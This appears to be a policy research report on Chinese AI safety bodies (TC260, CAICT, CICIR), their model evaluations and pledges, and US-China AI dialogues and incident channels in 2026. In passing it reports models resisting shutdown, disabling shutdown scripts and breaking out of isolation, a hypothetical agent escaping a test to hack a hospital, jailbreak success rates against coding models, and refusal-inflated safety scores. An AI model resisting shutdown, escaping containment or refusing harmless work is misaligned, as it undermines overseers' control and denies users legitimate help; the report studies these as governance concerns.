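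Chinese legal scholars describe the same gap. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, has said that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government in time, according to a summary in ChinAI. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argued in late 2025 that a law should give the State Council explicit authority to suspend dangerous AI development, which suggests that this authority is not already clear.

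The comparison with AI companions suggests that Chinese authorities can move quickly when they want to. In edition 2.0 of its voluntary Framework, TC260 warned about emotional dependence on AI that imitates people. The CAC then drafted rules for such services, and the final version bans anyone from offering virtual partners or virtual family members to minors, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reported. A binding rule followed the voluntary warning within about a year, while the warnings about weapons are two years old. The Framework may have had little to do with the ban, since lawsuits and press reports about chatbots and teenagers gave regulators plenty of other reasons to act.

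This could change. On 10 September 2026, four days before edition 3.0, AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), had flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI. A rule is more likely if the regulator shares the committee's concerns, because the CAC can propose standards as well as approve them.

### The May 2026 opinions on agents

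On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's planning agency) and MIIT jointly issued opinions on AI agents. Such "opinions" are official policy instructions, and they carry more political weight than anything TC260 publishes in its own name. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) includes a translation.

The three agencies want developers to divide an agent's decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. For example, an agent that manages a company's email might sort messages by itself, ask before replying to a customer, and leave contracts for a person to sign. The user must always keep the right to know what the agent is doing and the final say over it.

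How strictly the government supervises an agent depends on where people use it. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide which uses to permit, and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the agencies prefer self-assessment and supervision by platforms. They also support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, the media and public security.

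Parts of the opinions resemble TC260's work. The passage on the user's final say is close to TC260's advice on human control in edition 2.0. TC260's secretariat had released a technical report on agents in March 2026, two months before the opinions. AI Safety in China describes a 90-page TC260 report that groups the risks of agents by what an agent can do, such as perceive and plan. The CAC guides TC260 and co-signed the opinions, so its officials could easily have used the committee's research.

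None of this is strong evidence that the drafters used the Framework. The agencies say they are implementing the State Council's "AI+" policy, which promotes AI throughout the economy, and do not mention the Framework when explaining the document's purpose. Human control is also a very common idea. Geopolitechs compares the passage to European discussions of "meaningful human control", which the drafters could equally have read.

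TC260's grading method considers how intelligent a system is, while the three agencies grade agents by application and potential impact, without mentioning intelligence. If the agencies had worked from TC260's method, they would probably have kept its most distinctive factor or explained dropping it. The opinions and TC260's work most likely developed in parallel, with the CAC involved in both.

The opinions may in turn have influenced the Framework. TC260 added its appendix on agents four months after the CAC signed them, and the drafters must have known about them.

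A citation, or an explanatory note crediting TC260 with a particular clause, would be better evidence of what the drafters used. Without either, a researcher could search the Chinese texts for an unusual category or phrase that first appeared in TC260's work, since two groups might both think of human control but are unlikely to invent the same odd classification. An earlier draft of the opinions would be even more useful if it lacked a passage that the agencies added after TC260 published its report. A drafter could also say in an interview where an idea came from, although people tend to overstate their own part.

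The agencies say little about catastrophe, though they list loss of operational control among the security risks, next to data poisoning and privacy leaks. Geopolitechs notes that they concentrate on deployment and compliance, and that many Chinese experts consider American fears about agents unrealistic, because people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and permissions, or shut it down. Four months later, TC260 described incidents in which models disabled shutdown scripts and broke out of isolation, which challenge that confidence fairly directly.

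### How CAICT tests models

CAICT runs its evaluations on a platform called Fangsheng, named after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. The tests cover a model's abilities, readiness for practical use and safety. By March 2024, CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*.

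The safety part began separately in April 2024 as the AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT developed with the AI Industry Alliance. It has 400,000 questions in Chinese, covering text, images and video. By August 2024, CAICT had arranged them in three groups. "Social ethics" includes bias, insults and mental health, "data security" covers leaks of personal and corporate information, and "bottom lines and red lines" covers politically sensitive and illegal content. CAICT also added attacks such as jailbreaks.

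#### The first round

In the first round, CAICT put 7,343 questions to eight models. Seven were Chinese, among them Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Zhipu's ChatGLM3, and the eighth was Meta's Llama 2. Each model received two scores. If a model answers *a* questions accurately and appropriately and refuses *r* of the *n* questions, then:

- Responsibility Score = *a* / *n*
- Safety Score = (*a* + *r*) / *n*

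Suppose one model answers 6,000 questions well and refuses 1,000, while another answers 1,000 well and refuses 6,000. Both have a Safety Score of about 95 per cent, but their Responsibility Scores are about 82 and 14 per cent. The second model is as "safe" as the first but almost useless, and a model that refused everything would have a perfect Safety Score. CAICT was sensible to report both scores, and anyone who sees a company advertise only its Safety Score should ask for its Responsibility Score. CAICT did not say which model earned which scores.

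Only two of the 12 question categories in that round, dangerous chemicals and "anti-human tendencies", came close to frontier risks. CAICT's wider scheme also has a category that Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI, translates as "Appeal for power" and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates as "appeals for rights". The Chinese words for "power" and "rights" are both pronounced *quanli* and differ by one character. CAICT wrote the character for "rights". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* says this could be a typing error, since CAICT's graphic contained others, but that "rights" is more likely.

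The difference matters because power-seeking by a model is a classic worry about loss of control, whereas a chatbot's request for legal rights may just be repeated from science fiction. These questions test only a model's statements about itself, and a model that would resist shutdown in practice could still give a polite, reassuring answer.

#### Coding models

CAICT's most useful published results concern cyberattacks. In July 2025 it tested 15 open-source models that write code: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. Ding had earlier concluded that the safety benchmark was narrowing to cover little more than hallucination, but he withdrew that judgement in ChinAI after finding these tests.

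CAICT tested three kinds of task. In the first, testers described a program in words and asked the models to write it. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of the more advanced prompt attacks. In the second, testers asked the models to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, and the models resisted 53.7 per cent of the time. In the third, the models explained code in words. They made errors here too, but CAICT thought the potential for misuse was lower.

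These are bad results, and CAICT deserves some credit for publishing them about leading Chinese companies. They are hard to interpret without more detail, because "working attack code" could mean anything from a classroom exercise to a serious weapon. The tests also measured what a model gives a person who asks, not whether an agent can break into a defended network by itself, a question that became much more pressing in 2026.

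Other CAICT results are even harder to use. CAICT reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a 200 per cent higher rate when testers tried to trick it. The rate therefore tripled, but a rise from 1 to 3 per cent would be much less worrying than one from 20 to 60 per cent.

In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT also found that 6 per cent of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 wrote out before answering involved "sensitive categories". It called this a new type of content security risk. Western researchers check this kind of reasoning for signs of deception. The two aims could conflict, because training a model to keep sensitive material out of its reasoning may also make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model will do.

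#### Where loss of control ranks

CAICT explained its priorities in a 58-page safety report on 24 November 2025. It ranks risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are common but not very severe. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence is "medium-low" because CAICT thinks it unlikely in the near future, though the harm would be very great. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

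This ranking helps explain why CAICT has published detailed tests of coding models but little on loss of control. The ranking is a reasonable way to divide a limited budget if the estimate of likelihood is right and CAICT revises it often. Two months later, CAICT cited experiments in which models resisted shutdown, which suggests that the technology was more mature than the ranking implied.

The November report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China found this surprising, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of the topic. CAICT did acknowledge that foreign benchmarks tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

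The tests that CAICT announced for 2026 are broader but just as practical, covering coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones, automated testing by agents, and the "autonomy rate" of AI coding. After companies register, CAICT evaluates their products in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. The autonomy-rate test may interest researchers who worry about AI automating its own development, although a company could also use a high rate to advertise a product.

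Like CAICT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre is an MIIT institute. In 2026 it began recruiting companies to build another safety benchmark because it thought existing frameworks were inadequate. According to the South China Morning Post's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. TC260's standard on generative AI services also lists 31 risks, so the centre probably took its list from there. That would be a fairly good sign of TC260's influence, since an MIIT institute would be building a test around a standard from a committee that the CAC chairs.

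### The companies' safety commitments

In December 2024, CAICT drafted and released a set of safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance. The Alliance had written a pledge before, in 2019, but it consisted of general principles such as making AI enhance well-being. The new one asks companies to do more specific things. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contain six promises:

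1. Name a leader and a team responsible for safety, set "realistic" risk baselines, and manage risk from development to deployment.
2. Test models with specialist red teams before releasing or updating them.
3. Protect training data from poisoning and users' data from leaks.
4. Monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, and prepare for security incidents.
5. Publish safety measures and explain what a model can and cannot do.
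6. Study risks in frontier applications such as agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements", and share the findings.

Seventeen companies signed at first, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. The English list also includes "Beijing DeepQuest", a literal translation of DeepSeek's Chinese name. By January 2026 CAICT counted 22 signatories, compared with the 20 it counted for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

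*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) treats the Chinese pledge as evidence that Chinese and Western companies were moving closer. Both pledges include commitments such as red-teaming and public reporting. But the Seoul signatories also promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Chinese companies promised to set baselines but did not say what they would do if a model crossed one. This is the most important difference between the two texts because the Seoul promise is the only one that could stop a release.

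In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done under the pledge's six headings, and CAICT has a website for the disclosures. This is more follow-up than many voluntary pledges get. However, the companies described their own conduct, and CAICT, which collected the descriptions, had drafted the pledge and wants it to succeed. Outsiders would need test results to know whether the companies' models became safer.

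The pledge also changed that month. On 26 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yu Xiaohui led the release of CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and another research institute. CAICT said that the new text added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. A new seventh commitment is to take part in global dialogues and share experience of managing risk, and the sixth now calls for companies to study and prevent the misuse of AI in frontier fields and high-risk situations.

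But the sixth commitment in the 2025 version no longer mentions agents, robots or "uncontrollable elements". The 2024 version called on companies to consider whether a system might behave in ways that nobody could control, while the 2025 version covers only how people might misuse it. CAICT did not mention this change when it announced the new text, and the change may only reflect the tidying of a long sentence. Either way, the 2025 text is stronger on misuse and weaker on loss of control, which matters if it is cited as progress on frontier risk.

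The new text is written on behalf of CnAISDA's members and lists no company signatories, so it is unclear whether the companies that signed in 2024 have accepted the additions. CAICT promised to work with signatories on disclosure and on "testing and verification", which would be an improvement if CAICT checked the companies' claims and published its findings. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, warn more generally that CnAISDA faces obstacles in turning its ambition into influence.

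### The planned ethics-review centre

In August 2025, MIIT and other departments published draft measures on ethics management and services for AI. A year later, CAICT's Technology Ethics Research Center was planning a new centre to provide such services by reviewing the ethics of AI projects and advising companies, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). Bi Chunli, the research centre's deputy head, said in a presentation that work would speed up in the second half of 2026.

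Ethics review could become an important safeguard if, as Zhang Linghan says, China relies largely on the ethical conduct of frontier researchers. Before a laboratory began an experiment on self-improving agents, a reviewer could ask how it would contain the experiment, whereas CAICT's benchmarks generally test finished models. But the review could also be mostly paperwork about privacy and discrimination. Much will depend on whether the centre can reject a project and whether a company can then go to a more lenient reviewer.

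The institute could also have a conflict of interest, because it would both advise companies on passing reviews and carry out those reviews, while continuing to sell tests and draft standards. Accountancy firms have had well-known problems with combining similar roles.

### Subjects for a foreign technical partner

The coding tests are probably the best place for a foreign laboratory or safety institute to start. CAICT has real data, and both countries recognise the risk. The models are also open, so a foreign team can download them and test for itself which are most easily misused, without asking CAICT to name them. The two sides could compare what they count as working attack code and who qualifies as a non-expert. The two sides should be more careful about exchanging the prompts that worked, because a collection of successful attacks is useful to attackers.

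Scoring is another good subject for discussion. Every evaluator has to penalise dangerous answers without rewarding a model for refusing harmless questions, and CAICT's two scores address this problem. Engineers can discuss it without agreeing about politics, but they would need to separate questions about, say, dangerous chemicals from those about political content. A foreign institute that endorsed a score that combined them would also be endorsing censorship.

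Work on loss of control would take more preparation. CAICT knows the foreign research and has recommended setting traps for deceptive models, so a visitor could propose jointly running one such test on an open Chinese model. Shanghai AI Laboratory may be further along, since its researchers published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), an assessment devoted to frontier risks, in February 2026. But CAICT already has a programme through which companies submit their products, so a test it adopted could become routine.

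Foreigners can sometimes give their views on Chinese standards without a dialogue. In April 2026, CAICT presented a draft industry standard on the security of AI devices at a meeting in Yichang, where experts from Apple and Samsung commented on it alongside those from Chinese manufacturers (CAICT, 2026). The draft covers how an agent proves its identity and what it may access, which are also problems for agents made outside China. In summer 2025, CAICT launched an initiative on the safety of open-source models with partners that included the British Standards Institution and a UN agency, according to City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025).

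More ambitiously, Zhou Bowen has suggested that countries explore ways to recognise each other's evaluation results. A developer could then, for example, test a model once and use the result in both China and Britain. For this to work, each side would have to trust the other's laboratories and know which model received which score, so CAICT would have to name the models in its published results, most of which are now anonymous.

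## Who attended which dialogues

CICIR has a longer public record of talks with foreigners than CAICT or TC260, but most of those talks concern cyberspace or foreign policy. CAICT and TC260 appear mainly at technical and standards meetings. A university is usually the Chinese host of the main unofficial dialogues on AI, and the public records of those dialogues list nobody from these three bodies.

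### CICIR's cyber talks with CSIS

CICIR's best-documented dialogue is the cybersecurity dialogue it ran with CSIS, the Washington think tank. The two institutes' joint statement, quoted by Rosenzweig in *US-China Cyber Dialogue*, dates the first meeting to 2009, while CSIS (2011) gives 2010.

The fourth meeting took place at CICIR's headquarters in Beijing on 30 and 31 May 2011. CSIS brought academics, technical experts and officials from the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security. The Chinese delegation included people from the foreign ministry, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Ministry of Public Security and MIIT, CAICT's parent. CSIS does not mention the MSS, although CICIR very likely belongs to it. Earlier rounds had covered sovereignty, norms and the use of force in cyberspace.

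The format let officials talk without negotiating. James Lewis of CSIS, who brokered the meetings, said in Mail & Guardian's *US and China engage in cyber war games* (2012) that officials "start out as observers and become participants" and could speak more freely because two think tanks were the organisers. Lewis coordinated the exercises with the State Department and the Pentagon. Both refused to tell the newspaper which of their officials took part.

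The institutes ran two exercises in 2011. In the first, in Beijing, each side described what it would do if attacked by a sophisticated virus such as Stuxnet, which had disabled centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. In the second, in Washington that December, each side knew that the attack had come from the other country. Lewis thought the first went well and the second "not so well". The newspaper called these exercises war games. A participant writing in CFR's *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017) considers that label inaccurate because the two sides only talked through their responses and what they would expect from each other.

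In June 2012 the participants agreed that limiting the use of cyber weapons would serve both countries, and recognised that the two governments lacked a good channel for a crisis. *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying* (Lemos, 2012) reports that they reached no agreement on espionage, the main American complaint. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, who attended, took the size of the Chinese delegation as a sign that Beijing felt increasingly vulnerable.

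CICIR and CSIS wrote in their joint statement that their agreements had "directly promoted" cooperation between the two countries. That may be true, but they were assessing a dialogue they had organised themselves. The statement is more useful for its separate lists of agreed and unresolved points, which few later AI dialogues have published.

#### The rounds of 2017

The tenth round took place in Beijing in January 2017. The institutes had held six meetings by about mid-2012, so the pace had slowed considerably. CFR's participant reported that the Chinese speakers did not officially represent their government and disagreed among themselves. They doubted the American evidence that Russia had hacked the Democratic National Committee, and some were interested in a neutral third party that could identify attackers.

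This round also brought encouraging news about an official channel. The US Department of Homeland Security and China's Ministry of Public Security had taken almost nine months to set up an email address for contacting each other, and some people had mocked them for it. According to the Chinese side, by January 2017 the two agencies had used it for more than 2,000 incidents, mainly botnets, counterfeit sites and website vulnerabilities. The official talks that created the address deserve most of the credit, but an outside expert learned at the unofficial meeting that it worked and could say so publicly.

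At the next meeting, in November 2017, the American side passed on a mild warning about "backsliding" on the 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi not to hack each other's companies for commercial gain. Segal (2017), who recounts the warning in *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*, heard no Chinese response.

The Chinese side was unwilling to discuss military operations in cyberspace, which Segal attributed to anger over the American indictment of five PLA hackers. When the Americans asked whether articles by Chinese defence analysts reflected official thinking, they were told to stick to official documents, which contained no guidance on the question. The PLA had sent people to the 2011 meeting, so a ministry's presence at a dialogue does not guarantee that anyone will discuss its work.

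The public record of the series appears to end there. Neither institute seems to have announced that the series was over, and the meetings could have continued without publicity or turned into something else.

### CICIR's talks with Europe and Japan

CICIR also hosts the Sino-European Cyber Dialogue with The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS). The eighth meeting, in Beijing in September 2019, had 42 participants. According to HCSS, they included representatives of eleven European governments, the EU and several Chinese ministries. Afterwards CICIR gave the Europeans a research paper on sovereignty in cyberspace.

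At the ninth meeting, held in Berlin and online in October 2021, the two sides briefed each other on how they handled AI and other subjects. More than 50 academics and officials attended, including many European cyber ambassadors. HCSS's account is the clearest public record of CICIR taking part in an exchange on AI with foreign officials, but it gives no details of what anyone said about AI. The meeting also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when AI risk looked very different.

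HCSS called this dialogue "track 1.5" in 2019 and "track-2" in 2021. Officials attended both meetings and both had government support, so the change of label doesn't indicate who took part.

CICIR also works with European lawyers. In October 2025 it helped run the fifth annual meeting, in Suzhou, of an expert group on how international law applies in cyberspace. Its partners were Xiamen University, the EU's Institute for Security Studies and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Sino-European Expert Working Group on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*. The group could be relevant to AI, since lawyers would have to decide who is responsible if an AI agent broke into a foreign network without instructions.

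CICIR's dialogue with the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA) is broader. The two held their 16th round in Tokyo on 14 October 2025, with CICIR vice president Li Kai leading the Chinese delegation. JIIA (2025) reports that they discussed relations among China, Japan and the United States, and wider international developments, but does not mention AI. The subject could easily have come up, but the present evidence is not enough to count this as an AI dialogue.

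CICIR is an experienced host that can bring Chinese ministries to a meeting, at least on cybersecurity. It is less certain that CICIR could do the same on AI, because the CAC and MIIT have their own institutes and would not need CICIR to introduce them.

### Unofficial dialogues on AI

| Dialogue | Hosts | Track | AI topics | Public output | People from the three bodies named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
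| China-US Dialogue on AI and International Security, since 2019; 14 rounds by February 2026 | Tsinghua's CISS; Brookings | II | Loss of control, risk tiers, misuse by non-state actors, nuclear weapons | Short notices | None |
| China-Europe Dialogue on AI and International Security; five rounds by February 2026 | Tsinghua's CISS; Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | II | Military AI, misuse by non-state actors | Notices; summary of four rounds | None |
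| Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy; eighth round, October 2025 | China-U.S. Green Fund; National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | II | Safety standards, testing, loss of control | Consensus agreement with list of delegates | None |
| China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue; third round, August 2026 | Party's International Department; Asia Society | 1.5 | Cooperation on AI, among other subjects | Press release and news reports | None; think tanks not identified |
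| Sino-European Cyber Dialogue; ninth round, October 2021 | CICIR; HCSS | 1.5 or II | National policies on AI | Short notice | CICIR, as host |

#### Tsinghua's two series

The longest series of dialogues on AI is between Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University. More than 30 people attended the 13th round in Dubai in November 2025, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). They discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each country means by "loss of control". They also worked through two scenarios, one about non-state actors and one about AI systems that behave inconsistently.

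The notice names only two participants, CISS's director Da Wei and Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense. CISS (2026) reports that a 14th round followed in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, with more than 40 people and a similar agenda that again included the terminology of loss of control. Discussing the meaning of that phrase in two consecutive rounds was probably useful, because TC260's Framework uses it for several quite different problems.

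CISS's series with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, focuses more on war. Participants in the third round met in Seoul in September 2024 to work through military AI scenarios, according to CISS (2024). More than 30 scholars attended the fourth round in Munich in February 2025 (CISS, *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

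In one scenario, a navy's AI system that advises officers mistakes a civilian vessel for a military one. The system might have learned from poor data, and the officers might trust it too readily. The other country would then have to work out whether the resulting incident was deliberate, but the two sides have no standard way to communicate about it. In CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the hosts recommend sharing information about such incidents and slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages.

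The hosts also recommend inviting representatives of defence, foreign-policy and governance institutions as observers, which suggests that officials had not regularly attended in that role. The summary describes the participants only as people from think tanks, international organisations, technology companies and universities. CAICT and CICIR could both fit that description.

The fifth round, in February 2026, was smaller, with just over 20 people. A second notice from CISS (2026) shows that it met in Munich the day before the Brookings series did. CISS presumably brought many of the same Chinese experts to both.

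#### The digital economy talks

The most informative record is the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), which comes from a dialogue that covers much more than AI. It sets out what the two sides agreed in Beijing at the end of October 2025 and lists the delegates with their employers or positions. It lists none of the 16 Chinese delegates under CAICT, CICIR or TC260. They came from universities, industry associations, companies and other institutes.

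The absence of delegates from CAICT and TC260 is surprising, because several of the recommendations concern their work. The participants wanted the two governments to begin talks on AI safety with a focus on "interoperable evaluation and testing methods". They thought making tests compatible was a more realistic near-term goal than writing uniform standards. Delegates from either body could have said how much Chinese tests and standards would have to change.

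The group also called for a high-level dialogue on loss of control among leading laboratories and AI safety experts, protected from changes in relations between the two governments. It recommended a mutual agreement not to launch cyberattacks on AI data centres. Participants complained that official contacts were "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained", and wanted more Track II talks that could lead to Track 1.5 and then Track 1.

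One delegate, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, is a deputy director of CISS and also took part in the third and fifth rounds of the China-Europe series. The unofficial AI dialogues seem to draw on a fairly small group of Chinese experts, who are easier to trace in the records than anyone from the three bodies.

#### The Party's dialogue with the Asia Society

The International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee has run a Track 1.5 dialogue with the Asia Society since 2023. Global Times reported that about 40 people attended the third round in August 2026. Participants discussed political trust, trade and cooperation on AI.

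The Party treated the meeting as important. Liu Haixing, the department's head, addressed it, and Wang Huning, China's top political adviser, met the American delegates the day before. The Americans told their hosts that both countries should guard against the risks of AI. Chinese think tanks attended, but the report does not name them. CICIR's work on the United States would have made it an obvious choice, but its attendance is only a guess.

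### CAICT and TC260 in technical bodies

CAICT's clearest international role is at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. China made the April 2025 submission that described CAICT. A government presumably checks what it submits in its own name, so this is better evidence of official standing than a seat at an unofficial dialogue. ITU participants argue over technical documents, and they have less reason than dialogue participants to speculate about what their government might accept.

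TC260 is China's counterpart to SC 27, the committee on information security, cybersecurity and privacy that the standards organisations ISO and IEC run jointly. This is why foreign experts from that field came to TC260's standards week in Kunming in September 2025. SC 42, the international committee on AI, has a different Chinese counterpart, the AI subcommittee of TC28. A foreign expert who hopes to meet the Framework's drafters at an international AI standards meeting may therefore meet MIIT's people instead.

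Standards meetings also leave a more detailed written record than most dialogues. A draft with comments shows which clause a delegation wanted to change, whereas most dialogue notices report only that the two sides had a useful discussion. But delegates keep to the agenda, which often does not include loss of control over AI.

### The government talks

Beijing and Washington held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. AI Safety in China credits the talks with an agreement later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years.

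In September 2023, Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing and European Commission Vice-President Vera Jourova chaired talks in Beijing that covered AI and cross-border data flows, according to ThePrint's *China and EU hold talks on AI, cross-border data flow*. The talks were the first of their kind in three years, so China's dialogues with the EU, like those with the United States, have had long gaps.

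#### From May to September 2026

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that its purpose would be to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors, and that talks could start within four to eight weeks. The Chinese announcement gave no details. In July there was still little information about the dialogue, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

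The talks took place in New York on 20 September, about 18 weeks after the visit. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one with the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, is almost entirely about trade. It has one sentence on AI and names no technical experts.

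China's Ministry of Commerce described this as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to a CCTV News headline. It presumably meant the first under the new arrangement, since the Geneva talks took place two years earlier. The description suggests that trade officials had taken over at least part of a subject that the foreign ministry led in 2024. The foreign ministry still has a role, and its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 28 September that China was ready to continue the government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua.

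None of the three bodies belongs to either ministry. Their experts could still join a delegation if their own ministry sent them or if He's team asked for technical help. But what a foreigner tells CAICT before a round of talks may not reach the negotiators.

#### The incident line

At the New York meeting, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

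It accepted within a week, when Xi visited Washington. The two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but used different names for them. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House used Trump's preferred term, writing of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". The Chinese text, released the following day, does not use the term.

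The two governments' texts differed even on timing. The American text put the next exchange "by November", as did *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), while the Chinese text put it "in November". These differences are small, but they are a reason to compare both governments' versions before quoting an agreement.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the Washington summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. This is fair, because the two governments had promised to create a channel but had not settled how it would work. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

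If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's network, the company would probably notice first. It would need to know whether the incident was serious enough to report, which Chinese agency to tell and how quickly. That agency would have to decide how much to tell the Americans, who would want technical details that the company might regard as secret. If the Americans noticed the intrusion first, they would also need some reason to believe it was an accident.

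The three bodies could be useful even if none of them runs the channel. Chinese officials could use TC260's guide to grading AI security incidents to decide what to report, and CAICT's testers may be able to help explain what went wrong. CNCERT-CC, the emergency response centre that organised the second edition of the Framework, seems a more natural choice than the other two to run the channel, but there is no public evidence that the government has chosen it.

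The 2016 email address is a helpful precedent. It took a long time to set up, but the agencies did use it, mostly for routine problems. A channel that officials regularly use for small incidents would probably work better in an emergency than one they have never tried.

#### The November agenda

玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gave the most detailed Chinese preview of the November talks. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, and it cited people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. It expected three subjects:

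- how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what should happen if a country fails to report
- how to place AI governance in a wider framework in which China takes a full part and other countries have a voice.

TC260 has worked on the first subject since at least 2025, and the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue discussed risk tiers in both Dubai and Munich. Yuyuan Tantian also spoke to a central participant in the Track II talks. The negotiators could have taken the idea from either source, or they could have realized on their own that they needed a shared definition before they could report anything.

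In May 2026, four months before Bessent's proposal on incident reporting, Xiao Qian publicly called for ways to communicate about AI incidents, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University called for incident reporting and early warning. A CICIR essay from the same week discussed loss of control, but the available accounts of it do not mention a similar proposal.

On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI as well as the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CAICT's experts would have the most to offer on testing. If the two sides get as far as comparing test procedures, they will need engineers present, and the American side would have good reason to ask whether CAICT's will attend.

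Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific economic summit (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The next day Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers far more decisions than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision.

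Bessent's remarks are an American official's account of a conversation between presidents. They do not establish that the separate AI dialogue took place that week, or that anyone from CAICT, CICIR or TC260 was present.

### Missing names

Participant lists vary so much in completeness that a missing name does not always mean the person was absent. The National Committee published a list of delegates for October 2025, so it is reasonable to conclude that nobody attended that round as a representative of the three bodies. CISS named only two of the more than 30 people at the Dubai meeting, so someone from CAICT could have attended without any public record of it.

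Organisers often have good reasons for this. Segal wrote about the 2017 cyber talks without attributing remarks to anyone, as the participants had agreed. Chinese experts may also have more to lose than their foreign colleagues if a newspaper links them to a frank comment.

A full list can mislead too, because it usually gives only one or two positions for each person. The National Committee lists Dennis Blair, who led the American delegation, as a visiting professor at the University of North Carolina, but he is also a retired admiral and a former US director of national intelligence. Similarly, a CAICT engineer might appear under the AI Industry Alliance or a TC260 working group.

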